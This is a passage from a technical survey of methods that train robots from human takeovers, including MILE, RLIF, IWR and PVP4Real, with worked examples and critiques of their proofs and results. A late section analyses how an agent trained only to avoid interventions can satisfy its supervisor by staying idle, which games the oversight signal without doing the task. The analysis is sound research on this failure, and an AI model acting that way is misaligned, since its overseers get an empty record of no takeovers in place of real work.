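Korkmaz and Bıyık apply the noisy-rational model to single moments of robot control. In MILE, the supervisor compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do next. This expectation is her mental model of the robot.

If she had control, she would choose her action by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1:

π_h(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum over a′ of exp(Q(s, a′)))

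Whether she takes control depends on a probit gate:

P(takeover | s, a) = F(Q(s, a) − (the average of Q(s, a′) over the actions she expects from the robot) − c)

Here *a* is the action she would take, and the cost *c*, which represents the effort of stepping in, plays the part of the tolerance. Because her own action is also uncertain, the overall probability averages the gate over her possible actions:

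P(takeover | s) = sum over a of π_h(a|s) · P(takeover | s, a)

In the glass example, suppose the supervisor thinks the arm is equally likely to make the careful pass A and the close pass C, so she expects an average value of 8. By the Boltzmann rule, she would choose A with probability 0.72 and B with probability 0.27 if she had control. With a cost of 3.5 and a noise width of 2, the gate gives a takeover probability of 0.227 if she has A in mind and 0.106 if she has B in mind, or about 0.19 overall. This probability would be the same if the arm were about to hit the shelf. The takeover rate depends on the behaviour she expects, which matches the robot's behaviour only if her mental model is accurate.

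Using these formulas directly would require the Q-values, which the robot doesn't have. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this by taking logarithms of the Boltzmann rule. The denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels:

ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

For options A and B, whose more precise probabilities are 0.721 and 0.265, the left side is ln(0.721/0.265) = 1, which is the difference between their values of 10 and 9. A difference between log-probabilities can therefore replace every difference between Q-values in the gate, so the model no longer needs a separate value function. This also makes the model usable when the robot's movements are continuous and summing over all of them is impossible.

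MILE trains two neural networks, one for the supervisor's policy π_h and one for her mental model. The network for π_h is also the robot's new policy, so the robot learns to act as the supervisor would have acted. Engineers discard the mental model after training.

In tasks with continuous actions, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

J = λ · J₁ + (1 − λ) · J₂

The takeover loss J₁ compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether one occurred at each step. With a prediction of 0.19, the loss is −ln(0.81) = 0.21 for a step without a takeover and −ln(0.19) = 1.66 for a step with one. The policy loss J₂ is the negative log-probability of the actions the supervisor took while in control. Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5. J₂ trains only the policy, but J₁ trains both networks, so steps without a takeover also shape the policy. In tasks with a few discrete actions, a single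 loss replaces J₁ and J₂ by treating "no takeover" as an additional action.

The robot's own action appears in neither of the continuous losses. If the supervisor takes over, J₁ can fall because the mental-model network predicts worse behaviour from the robot or because the policy network rates her alternative more highly. The yes-or-no record of takeovers does not distinguish between the two. The recorded corrections help because they constrain the policy where she had control. In the real-robot experiment, Korkmaz and Bıyık also pretrained the mental model on three runs that they showed the supervisor beforehand.

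### Simulated supervisors and a robot with a peg

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated spacecraft landing and on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Each task started from a weak policy, and a stronger policy played the supervisor. They gave this supervisor a mental model by training a copy of the weak policy on 100 of that policy's runs. The supervisor then took over according to MILE's own gate.

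The experiments compared MILE with five alternatives. HG-DAgger trains only on the supervisor's corrections, and RLIF penalises the robot for takeovers. IWR and Sirius copy both the supervisor's and the robot's actions but weight them differently. The fifth was a plain network that predicted the supervisor's interventions without modelling her reasons. Every method received the same number of interventions.

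After one round of training, which used 15 runs in the arm tasks, MILE had the best or joint best result on all four tasks, tying with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the landing and with RLIF on the peg. In a second test on the drawer and the peg, the methods trained after every run for 20 rounds. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the policy that acted as the supervisor, then exceeded it, while the alternatives mostly fell short.

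MILE's advantage was largest when data were scarce. On the drawer task, the imitation methods became competitive once they also had complete expert demonstrations, though they levelled off near the expert's success rate. RLIF stayed behind MILE even with five demonstrations.

These simulations favour MILE because the supervisors decided exactly as the method assumes. They show that the training procedure can use the gate when the gate is correct, but they cannot show that people decide this way.

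The real-robot experiment avoided that problem by using a human supervisor. A robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box, with very little room for error. It worked from camera images and the position of its gripper, and its initial policy, trained on 120 human-guided runs, could not complete the task. The supervisor took over with a game controller whenever they wanted, and the robot trained after every three runs. MILE reached an 80 per cent success rate after four rounds, or 12 runs, while the imitation methods improved little. Korkmaz and Bıyık left out RLIF because it had performed worse in simulation.

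That result supports MILE as a way to train a robot from few takeovers. It is weaker support for the gate as a description of people. Korkmaz and Bıyık examined that separately in a study of ten users, and Teegavarapu and colleagues count the gate among the assumptions that their recordings contradict.

### A related method without a gate

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also replace values with log-probabilities, but they do not model the decision to take over. Their supervisor sees a forecast of the robot's path and takes over if it leads to trouble. Training treats this as a preference for her action *a*⁺ over the robot's action *a*⁻, with the logistic probability

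P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln π(a⁺|s) − ln π(a⁻|s))))

The method applies the same preference to the next few states on the forecast path, assuming the same correction would still help there. If it extends the preference too few steps ahead, the robot learns little about the dangerous states, but with too many steps, the method applies the correction in states where the supervisor would do something else.

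This removes the need to choose an effort cost. But the preferences come only from takeovers, so a pass that the supervisor stops one time in ten produces the same kind of training example as one she always stops. The runs she does not stop add nothing to the loss, and the takeover rate is not used to measure the gap.

### From a policy to a reward

Both methods produce a policy and no separate reward. But if MILE's assumptions are correct, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities under its policy equals the difference between their values. This holds even when both actions are acceptable, a case in which a threshold cannot distinguish them. The policy can therefore rank the arm's careful pass above its slow one, even if the supervisor hardly ever stops either.

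A reward that also works in new situations requires more. If V(*s*) is the value of the best action in state *s*, the earlier formula for turning values into a reward becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − gap(s, a) − γ · (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states)

Takeovers supply the gap, but V and the probabilities of the next states must come from somewhere else.

Potential shaping doesn't change the gaps, so a learner may choose any V. The simplest choice is 0 everywhere, which makes the reward of each action the negative of its gap. This reward leads to the right behaviour in the old kitchen. But if someone removes the shelf, the arm will still lose 4 points for the fast pass, although there is nothing left to hit. To fix V, the engineer needs an action of known value in every state. For instance, if staying put is always worth 0 and its gap in the glass example is 10, the best option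 there is worth 10.

Comparisons between whole runs leave fewer unknown constants to fix than takeovers, which leave one for every state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that Boltzmann comparisons reveal the return of every run up to a single constant that all runs share. That is enough to find the best policy, although it may not identify the reward.

MILE's robot does not know the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of the next states) at the start and does not learn them. Even a learner that knows them cannot fully determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action. If the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, these shifts matter when the outcome probabilities change in a new environment. The actions whose probabilities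 change could then have any combination of average rewards there, and some reward function would produce those averages while still fitting the old data perfectly. Data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

Finally, as under the threshold model, the gaps have no natural unit. The arm can rank its options without one, but it needs a unit to weigh the careful pass against something outside the log, such as the electricity it uses.

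### Choosing the cost and the noise

Korkmaz and Bıyık set MILE's cost and noise width by hand for each task rather than learning them. The last column below gives the takeover rate predicted from these settings when the supervisor's own action would be no better than the one she expects from the robot.

| Task | Cost c | Noise width | Predicted takeover rate at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing (simulated) | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
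| Button (simulated) | 150 | 200 | 0.23 |
| Drawer (simulated) | 60 | 75 | 0.21 |
| Peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 0.33 |
| Peg (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 0.24 |

The cost is 50 times as high for pressing a simulated button as for landing a simulated spacecraft, but it does not measure effort on a scale that can be compared across tasks. Korkmaz and Bıyık explain that log-probabilities vary in scale between the policies for different tasks, so they adjusted both numbers to keep the predicted takeover rates from jumping between extremes. In the simulations, they also tuned the cost to keep takeovers below 30 per cent of the record. The last column suggests that these settings also affect what a takeover means. In the landing task, a takeover is strong evidence that the supervisor expected something bad, while in the arm tasks the model predicts frequent takeovers even when she sees nothing to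 improve.

More data of the same kind would not determine these numbers if they can vary between situations. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for pairwise comparisons. The paper assumes that a person's choices depend on the difference in reward, how much attention she pays to that difference, and a default leaning towards one option. If attention and defaults can differ from one pair of options to the next, any set of rewards can explain the observed choices.

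The same algebra applies to takeovers. With a noise width of 2, a rate of 0.599 for the close pass fits a gap of 4 and a tolerance of 3.5 as well as it fits a gap of 8 and a tolerance of 7.5. The inversion in the glass example worked because one tolerance and one noise width applied to all five options. That assumption may be reasonable for one person doing one job, but it is doubtful if she watches the arm more closely when it nears the shelf.

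An engineer could estimate the supervisor's tolerance and noise width with a calibration like that of Ghosal and colleagues. The supervisor would watch runs whose values she and the engineer already know, and the engineer would record how often she takes over and fit both parameters to those rates. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this requires getting a person to adopt a known reward, which is easier in a grid of coloured cells than in a kitchen.

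## Training without a model of the supervisor's values

Calibrating a model of the supervisor takes work, so many engineers ignore why she took over. They train the agent either to copy what she did with the controls or to avoid whatever made her take them. Neither approach needs a formula for the probability of a takeover. But what the agent learns still depends on how the supervisor decides when to take over, because her decisions determine what goes into the log.

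### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger, which trains only on the steps under the supervisor's control, takes the first approach. As Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, describe it, this is ordinary behavioural cloning on those steps. Training minimises the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's action *a*ₕ:

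loss = average over her steps of (π(s) − aₕ)²

If she moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the left where the policy would have moved it 1 centimetre, that step adds 4 to the sum. In the glass example, if the arm starts on the close pass C and she steers it onto a wider path, it learns how to get from one to the other, but not that she would have let A and B go ahead.

Mandlekar and colleagues point out that discarding the agent's steps leaves nothing in the training data to keep the policy's behaviour stable where the supervisor did not intervene. The retrained policy may therefore behave quite differently from the one she supervised and make new mistakes where no corrections exist. Their alternative, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both kinds of step but draws half of the training examples from each. If a log holds 900 steps by the agent and 100 by the supervisor, each supervisor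 step counts nine times as much as each agent step.

The extra weight depends on an assumption about when people take over and let go. Many jobs for a robot arm contain bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as pushing a coffee pod into its holder. Mandlekar and colleagues assume that people take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and let go once it is through. IWR therefore has a rough model of takeovers, based on where the task is difficult rather than on how much value an action loses. The assumption seems reasonable for inserting a pod, but less so for a driver who takes the wheel because the car is following a lorry too closely.

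The IWR experiments used a simulated arm that people steered over the internet by moving a smartphone. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds of training. One operator worked on picking up a rod and threading it through a ring, and three worked on loading a coffee machine. The table gives the final success rates.

| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
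|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Twice as much demonstration data | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Both kinds of step, unweighted | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each figure comes from the best saved version of a policy, so all of them somewhat overstate performance. Each method's data also came from supervising a different policy, so Mandlekar and colleagues swapped the logs to check whether this explained the result. On the coffee-machine log collected with HG-DAgger, IWR still reached 85.6 per cent. But on the threading log collected with IWR, the unweighted mixture reached 86.0 per cent, almost as much as IWR itself. The benefit of the weights varied a lot between logs.

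IWR trains the agent to copy all its own steps, including those that led to a takeover. Mandlekar and colleagues partly want this, because it brings the agent back to places where it has corrections to follow. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), Peng, Liu and Zhou object that neither IWR nor HG-DAgger discourages the actions the supervisor overruled.

An agent that copies a supervisor's corrections also copies her hurried escapes from danger. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, when the car would do better to learn not to get so close.

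### RLIF: the takeover as the only reward

Luo and colleagues designed RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) for supervisors who notice mistakes but correct them badly. The method assumes only that a takeover is more likely when the agent does something bad.

Training begins with a few recorded runs and proceeds in rounds. In each round, the agent first trains by reinforcement learning on all the data collected so far. It then acts under supervision, and the method gives every step a reward:

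r(sₜ, aₜ) = −1 if the supervisor takes over at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise

After taking over, the supervisor may drive for a few steps and hand back control, and she may do this several times in one run. Her steps are also added to the data, but only as examples of what happens after certain actions, and the reward does not favour acting as she did. The agent then trains again on the enlarged data and starts the next round.

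Luo and colleagues trained the agent with an existing algorithm, RLPD, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. RLIF changes only the rewards in the data.

The penalty applies to a single step, but the Q-values of earlier actions also reflect it. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, an action that leads straight to a takeover is worth −1, provided no further takeover follows. An action ten steps earlier that makes the same takeover inevitable is worth −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. If another action avoids takeover altogether, it is worth 0, so the agent learns to turn away early. The engineer therefore doesn't have to decide how many steps before a takeover to label as bad, as they would with Expert Intervention Learning.

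Luo and colleagues ran a test on a 36-cell grid where a hidden reward favoured one route and a simulated supervisor took over according to the true values. They computed the agent's values exactly, without a neural network. The resulting policy matched the best one from start to goal, but the agent's values differed from the true ones, so it had learned what to do on this route without recovering the reward.

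### Results with good and bad experts

The larger simulations used a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen. Each simulated supervisor had a policy for operating the robot and a separate value function for judging the agent's actions, so a supervisor that operated the robot badly could still recognise a bad action. Luo and colleagues varied how well the supervisor operated the robot, and also ran a control condition in which the supervisor took over at random moments.

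In the table, the pen scores are success rates in per cent. For the other two tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90% | 88.47 | 42.87 | 73.47 | 74.27 |
| Pen | 40% | 80.87 | 34.13 | 60.00 | 29.33 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.04 | 28.33 | 28.53 | 9.47 |
| Walker | 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 | 112.70 |
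| Walker | 70% | 99.66 | 75.62 | 44.75 | 69.73 |
| Walker | 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 | 19.66 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.17 | 93.76 | 80.30 | 86.93 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.42 | 103.90 | 40.66 | 42.65 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108.01 | 75.12 | 25.20 | 24.37 |

RLIF gained most when the expert was weakest. With a walker expert at 20 per cent of the reference level, it scored 102.85, against 11.94 for HG-DAgger. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF does better than HG-DAgger on every task. But in their figures, HG-DAgger's average is slightly higher in one case, the best walker expert with random takeovers, though the margins of error overlap.

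The comparison also favours RLIF because its supervisor timed her takeovers using the separate value function, whereas the supervisor of the copying methods took over at random or when the agent's action differed too much from her own. A method that copies a supervisor who can barely walk would do badly even with better timing, so this probably doesn't explain the largest differences. But RLIF's advantage does depend on a supervisor who is much better at judging than at acting, and its scores fell when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate.

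Something other than the timing of takeovers must have contributed to RLIF's training, because RLIF did well on the hopper task even when takeovers were random. It scored between 75 and 104, beating HG-DAgger at each of the three levels of expert skill, as well as the 64.77 that behavioural cloning achieved with the starting data alone. With random takeovers, RLIF did badly on the pen task and with the weakest walker expert.

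The starting data may partly explain how an agent can learn from random takeovers. Training on the hopper began with 50 recorded expert runs, in which every step had a reward of 0, whereas the agent's own steps sometimes received a penalty. Maximising this reward therefore favours behaving like the recordings, even when the takeovers contain no information. The supervisor's actions after a takeover could have a similar effect, since the penalty falls on the agent's step just before she takes control. That would fit the walker results, where the score with random takeovers drops from 106.51 to 19.11 as the expert gets worse.

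Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It can't be complete, because the pen task also began with 50 expert runs and random takeovers worked poorly there. The hopper scores were also unstable, with a margin of about 29 points for the weakest expert. A run with the same starting data and no takeover penalties would show how much the penalties add.

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human supervisor, who took control by touching a 3D mouse. The arm worked from camera images and began with five imperfect demonstrations. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in all 20 test runs after six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets. In a second task, it unfolded a piece of cloth with a 95 per cent success rate after seven rounds. These results show that the method can work when a person decides when to take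 over, but the real-robot experiments included no comparison with random takeovers, so they don't show how much the timing mattered.

### The threshold in RLIF's guarantee

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the best policy an RLIF agent can be. Let V\* be the return of the best policy, V_exp the return of the supervisor's own driving, and V_ref the return of the reference policy by which she judges. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent's return V satisfies

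V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the supervisor's tolerance. The number ε is how often the agent's action differs from the reference policy's or from the supervisor's, whichever is more often. The first term on the right is the loss of the better of those two policies, and the second is the extra loss that the agent may add. With δ at 0.1, ε at 0.2 and γ at 0.99, the extra loss is at most

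0.1 × 0.2/0.01 = 2

The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so this is 2 points on a scale of 100.

The proof assumes that the supervisor takes over with a fixed probability β, greater than one half, if the value gap exceeds δ, and with probability 1 − β if it doesn't. If β is 0.95, an acceptable action leads to a takeover 5 per cent of the time and an unacceptable one 95 per cent. The proof also assumes that the agent can choose acceptable actions everywhere, so an agent that makes takeovers as rare as possible will do so. Each of its actions then loses at most δ, and only actions that depart from the comparison policy lose anything. Adding up these losses as in the guarantee of Xue and colleagues gives a bound of δε/(1 − γ).

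This supervisor follows the relative threshold model with some random errors. The algorithm doesn't use δ or β, so an engineer can run it without knowing them. The engineer can also run it for a supervisor who decides in some other way, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

Even the simulated supervisors didn't quite fit the proof, because the loss they would tolerate was not fixed. Luo and colleagues let the supervisor take over when the agent's action was worth less than about 97 per cent of her own. She would accept a loss of 3 if her action was worth 100, but only 0.3 if it was worth 10.

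The theorem also only weakly supports the claim that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, and the experiments are better evidence for it. Luo and colleagues derive an upper limit on DAgger's loss that lacks V_ref and therefore can't be lower than RLIF's. But a lower upper limit doesn't imply a lower loss. The policy they call DAgger in this analysis also maximises the takeover reward instead of copying corrections.

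### Imitating tolerance

In the glass example, the penalty can teach the arm to avoid three of the five options, but not to prefer the quicker of the other two, A and B. If the arm loses 1 point for each takeover, an option's average reward is minus its takeover rate. Under a sharp tolerance of 3.5, A and B therefore tie at 0. Random errors of the kind in Luo and colleagues' proof don't break the tie. With β at 0.95, A and B both average −0.05, and the other three average −0.95.

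With a supervisor who follows the earlier probit model, the same algorithm would rank all five options correctly if it had enough data, but it would still distort the differences between them. Staying put is 2 points worse than hitting the shelf, yet the rewards, −0.999 and −0.988, differ by only 0.011. The algorithm is identical in both cases, so the information about A and B can only come from how the supervisor decides.

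Changing the supervisor changes which options the arm learns to accept, even if the kitchen, the glass and the value of every option stay the same. A supervisor with a sharp tolerance of 0.5 would also stop B, and one with a tolerance of 5 would let C pass. An arm trained to avoid takeovers would therefore learn to accept only A under the strict supervisor, A and B under the original one, and A, B and C under the lenient one.

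The arm learns the line the supervisor draws between behaviour she lets pass and behaviour she stops. It doesn't copy her movements, so it may find a path she would never have taken herself, much as RLIF's walker outperformed its expert. If the value of B fell from 9 to 7, the arm would learn the same thing, because the gap of 3 would still be within her tolerance of 3.5. It would learn something different if she became more patient, even though the job had not changed. The takeovers don't determine which of the tied options the arm settles on, and Pronovost and colleagues analyse that choice geometrically.

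### Adding the penalty to a task reward

An engineer can break the tie between A and B by also supplying a task reward. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* for a simulated car that had to turn left across traffic or follow other vehicles through congestion. The car earned 10 points for finishing and lost 10 for a collision, with smaller deductions for the wrong speed or abrupt steering. It also lost 10 points when a human took over, but only at the first step of the takeover. Wu and colleagues argue that the later steps deserve no penalty because the human's driving has already replaced the bad behaviour.

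RLIF penalises the agent's last action before the takeover. In Wu and colleagues' method, the penalised entry in the data is the first step under human control, so it contains the human's action. The penalty therefore marks the situation as one to avoid, while a separate term trains the car to copy what the human did in it. With such a method, the arm in the glass example could learn to prefer A to B if the engineer's reward penalised delay, but it would learn this from the engineer rather than from the takeovers.

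Mixing the two rewards creates a new risk, because a large penalty for takeovers might change which policy is best for the task. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that it doesn't. They assume that the human always takes over just before an unacceptable state and that her judgement never varies. They then describe the penalty as potential shaping, with Φ equal to the penalty divided by γ in unacceptable states and 0 elsewhere. A step from an acceptable state into an unacceptable one adds

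γ · (−10/γ) − 0 = −10

which is the penalty for a takeover.

They concede that the assumption is hard to maintain in practice, since judgement varies between people and with a person's condition. The proof also has a gap. Potential shaping would have to add about 10.5 points (10/0.95, with γ at 0.95) when the car left the unacceptable state, and the method never does. If the human takes over in time to keep the car out of that state, the shaping term is 0 from the start, but the method still subtracts 10 points. The penalty can therefore change the best policy, for example by making a slow route that avoids takeovers better than a quick one that sometimes causes them.

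An experiment by Wu and colleagues bears on whether learning from takeover penalties depends less on good corrections than copying the corrections does. A trained model of a human driver acted as the supervisor, and they replaced a third of its actions with random ones without changing the conditions for a takeover. They compared two earlier methods that both used a task reward and a takeover penalty. The one that also copied the corrections lost 2.1 per cent of its average driving distance before a failure, while the other gained 3.6 per cent. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' case for RLIF, but the effects are small.

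### Proxy values

Peng and colleagues use the takeover to label two actions in the same state, the human's action *a*ₕ and the action *a*ₙ that the robot was about to take. Their method, PVP4Real, trains a value function towards +1 for the first and −1 for the second:

loss = (Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²

These are proxy values, since they stand in for Q-values but are not derived from a reward. A second rule spreads them to steps without a takeover by moving each step's value towards γ times the best value available in the next state. The robot then chooses actions with high proxy values, and a copying term keeps its actions close to the human's.

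The labels put the human's action 2 points above the robot's, whether the robot was about to pass close to the shelf or hit it. They also rely on the human's action being good, which Peng and colleagues assume outright. If the supervisor steers the arm onto the slow pass B, B gets the +1 even though A is better.

The proxy values also treat the approach to a takeover differently from RLIF. If a step takes the arm to the place where the supervisor grabs it, RLIF gives that step a reward of −1. Under the proxy values, the best action in the next state is the human's, worth +1, so the second rule pulls the step's value towards +γ. On their own, these rules don't discourage the arm from getting into trouble as long as it has seen how to get out. That may suit a delivery robot that can stop and turn round, but it is less suitable when getting into trouble is itself dangerous.

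Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot in the real world, with about 7 minutes of human supervision for each task. The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images. Its success rate over 20 trials was 100 per cent at moving straight, compared with 25 per cent for behavioural cloning with the same amount of human data. The rates were 85 and 50 per cent at avoiding fixed obstacles, 90 and 45 per cent at avoiding a walking person, and 100 and 60 per cent at emergency stops. The four-legged robot learned to follow a person and kept up in every trial, including sharp turns not seen in training, where behavioural cloning always failed.

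The real-robot experiments compared the method only with cloning, so it is unclear how much the proxy values added to the benefit of correcting the robot while it learned. In a driving simulation, the method completed the task more often than Expert Intervention Learning and needed less help from the expert. The simulated expert took over whenever it would have chosen the car's action with a probability below 0.05, so the threshold applied to actions rather than to their value.

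### When the agent learns to intervene

*UniIntervene++*, a successor to *UniIntervene* from October 2026, also trains an agent with interventions but is not a direct case of learning from human takeovers. It trains a scheduler that decides whether a robot should follow its current policy or use one of two automated helpers. One helper guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a programmed plan. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using a helper and for taking a long time.

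A human can still take over for safety, but neither the robot's policy nor the scheduler receives a penalty for it. The human's steps go into the robot's training data as further demonstrations. A takeover can also shorten the periods in which the robot practises without help, but it is never used to judge how good the robot's behaviour was.

In tests on five real tasks, the trained robots succeeded 89.67 per cent of the time. Humans had controlled 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 14.29 per cent in the best earlier method. Robots were under human or automated assistance for 56.04 per cent of the steps, so the automated helpers provided most of the supervision. The low rate of human control is therefore not evidence that the policy had learned what a person would tolerate.

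## Why avoiding takeovers can leave the task undetermined

A robot arm that never triggers a takeover may still do its job badly. If the supervisor only stops it near the shelf, it can avoid being stopped by never setting off. In *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (February 2026, revised as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*), Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa work out when avoiding takeovers is enough to produce good behaviour. Their supervisor can only make an emergency stop, so the agent has no corrections to learn from.

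### Policies as points in a polytope

The analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This description is the policy's visitation distribution *d*, in which later steps count for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (sum over steps t of γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t))

When γ is 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, and all the weights add up to 1. The policy can also be recovered from *d*, because π(*a*|*s*) is *d*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *d* over all actions in *s*. The only exceptions are states the agent never reaches, where its choices make no difference.

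Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that the supervisor stops action *a* in state *s*. The expected takeover rate is then a weighted sum:

takeover rate = sum over s and a of d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The takeover rate is linear in the visitation distribution *d*. If one policy has a rate of 0.10 and another 0.30, the distribution halfway between theirs has a rate of 0.20. The rate is not linear in the action probabilities. If a takeover only follows two risky choices in a row, each with probability *p*, it happens with probability *p*², so doubling *p* makes it four times as likely.

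The possible visitation distributions are those in which no entry is negative and the weight on each state equals the weight that flows into it from the start of the run and from earlier states. These conditions are linear, so the possible distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners like a cube, but usually in many more dimensions. A linear quantity reaches its minimum over a polytope on a face, which can be a single corner, an edge or a whole side. Training an agent to minimise takeovers therefore selects a face, and all policies whose distributions lie on that face are equally good by this measure.

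The glass example has only one decision, so the visitation distribution is the probability of each option, and the polytope has five corners, one per option. If the supervisor stops everything except A, the takeover rate is 0 only at A's corner, so the arm has to choose A to avoid takeovers. If she stops only D, every mixture of A, B, C and E has a takeover rate of 0.

The contrast is greater in longer tasks. Suppose every run takes the arm through the same ten states, with five possible actions in each. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Only one of these avoids takeovers if the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, but four fifths of them, or about 7.8 million, do if the supervisor stops only a single bad action in a single state.

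Avoiding takeovers can also rule out actions that the supervisor never stops. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if some policy avoids takeovers altogether, the face consists of exactly the policies that keep to an allowed set of actions. This set excludes every action the supervisor might stop and every action that might lead to a state where the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a stop. If the arm could drift into a corner that it can leave only by a movement the supervisor stops, the set excludes the drift too.

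### Informativeness

Counting the remaining policies is a poor way to measure what takeovers reveal, because those policies may all do the job equally well. Pronovost and colleagues instead measure informativeness in task reward. They look for the smallest ε that satisfies

|average reward of d − average reward of d′| ≤ ε for every d and d′ on the face

If ε is small, the takeovers are highly informative, and it hardly matters which of the remaining policies the agent picks. The next table gives this difference for six supervisors in the glass example.

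| Options she stops | Options left | Largest difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | A | 0 |
| C, D, E | A, B | 1 |
| D, E | A, B, C | 4 |
| E | A, B, C, D | 8 |
| C, D | A, B, E | 10 |
| D | A, B, C, E | 10 |

A supervisor who stops both C and D reveals less about the task than one who stops only E, because the first supervisor lets the arm do nothing.

The measure compares only policies that avoid takeovers. A perverse supervisor who stopped A, B and C would leave a difference of only 2 between the remaining policies, but the arm would have to hit the shelf or stay put. An engineer also can't calculate informativeness from a log, because that requires knowing the true reward.

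The result also depends on the takeover model. Under the probit model used earlier, A has the lowest takeover rate of the five options, so the minimum is at a single corner. By this definition, a noisy-rational supervisor is as informative as one who stops everything but A. In practice, sampling error or the preference for random behaviour that many training algorithms add can easily hide the difference of 0.066 between the rates of A and B.

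### A reward of zero inside the allowed set

That preference takes the form of a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm on which RLIF's training procedure builds, includes such a bonus. Combined with a penalty for takeovers, the agent maximises the expected value of

sum over steps t of γᵗ · (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) + α · entropy of π in state sₜ)

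where α sets the size of the bonus. If the agent keeps to the allowed set, φ is always 0 and only the entropy is left. As α shrinks towards 0, the agent therefore gives priority to avoiding takeovers and, among the policies that do so, ends up with the most random one. This is the policy it would have learned if someone had removed the disallowed actions and given every other action a task reward of zero.

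Pronovost and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem. Suppose training pulls the agent towards a reference policy. As the strength of that pull approaches zero, the agent keeps to the allowed set and behaves there as if each action's reward were the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, plus the entropy bonus. The ordinary entropy bonus corresponds to a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random, so the logarithmic reward is the same for every action.

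In the glass example, suppose the supervisor stops only C and D. The arm learns to choose A, B and E with probability 1/3 each, which earns

(10 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6.33

on average. Recording more takeovers wouldn't help, because the arm already avoids them perfectly. In longer tasks, the most random policy need not be uniform in every state. It favours actions that keep many options open later, which may have nothing to do with the job.

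Without an entropy bonus, the remaining policies all score equally on the objective, so the result depends on where training started and how it went. No rule for choosing among them can be right for every task if it uses only the face. Any other policy on the face with a different visitation distribution must take some action in some state more often or less often than the policy the rule selects. If the task rewards that difference, the other policy is better. The takeovers would be the same whichever way the task was defined, so the agent needs information about the task from another source.

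### How this fits with RLIF's guarantee

This result is compatible with the limit Luo and colleagues proved on how much worse than the best policy an RLIF agent can be, because their guarantee assumes informative takeovers. RLIF's supervisor is likely to take over in every state where the value gap exceeds δ, so each action on the face loses at most δ. If she judges by the best policy, the average rewards of any two policies on the face differ by at most δ per step, so a small δ gives a small ε.

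The random errors assumed in that proof don't change which policies minimize takeovers, because all acceptable actions still have the same takeover rate and all unacceptable actions have a higher one.

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues also examine how much freedom the takeovers leave. They measure the size of the set of takeover-minimising policies by the largest difference in action probabilities between any two policies in it. Their lemma states that this size decreases as δ grows, but their proof correctly shows the opposite, since every policy that satisfies a strict supervisor also satisfies a more lenient one. The proof's result is consistent with the polytope analysis.

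The supervisor who stops only C and D doesn't fit RLIF's assumption for any δ, because she stops C, which has a gap of 4, but not E, which has a gap of 10. Her choices may still be sensible, since she might be there to protect the shelf and the glass and not to keep the arm moving. But the guarantee doesn't cover her takeovers, and an engineer who relied on it would have no warning that the arm might learn to stay still.

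### Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning

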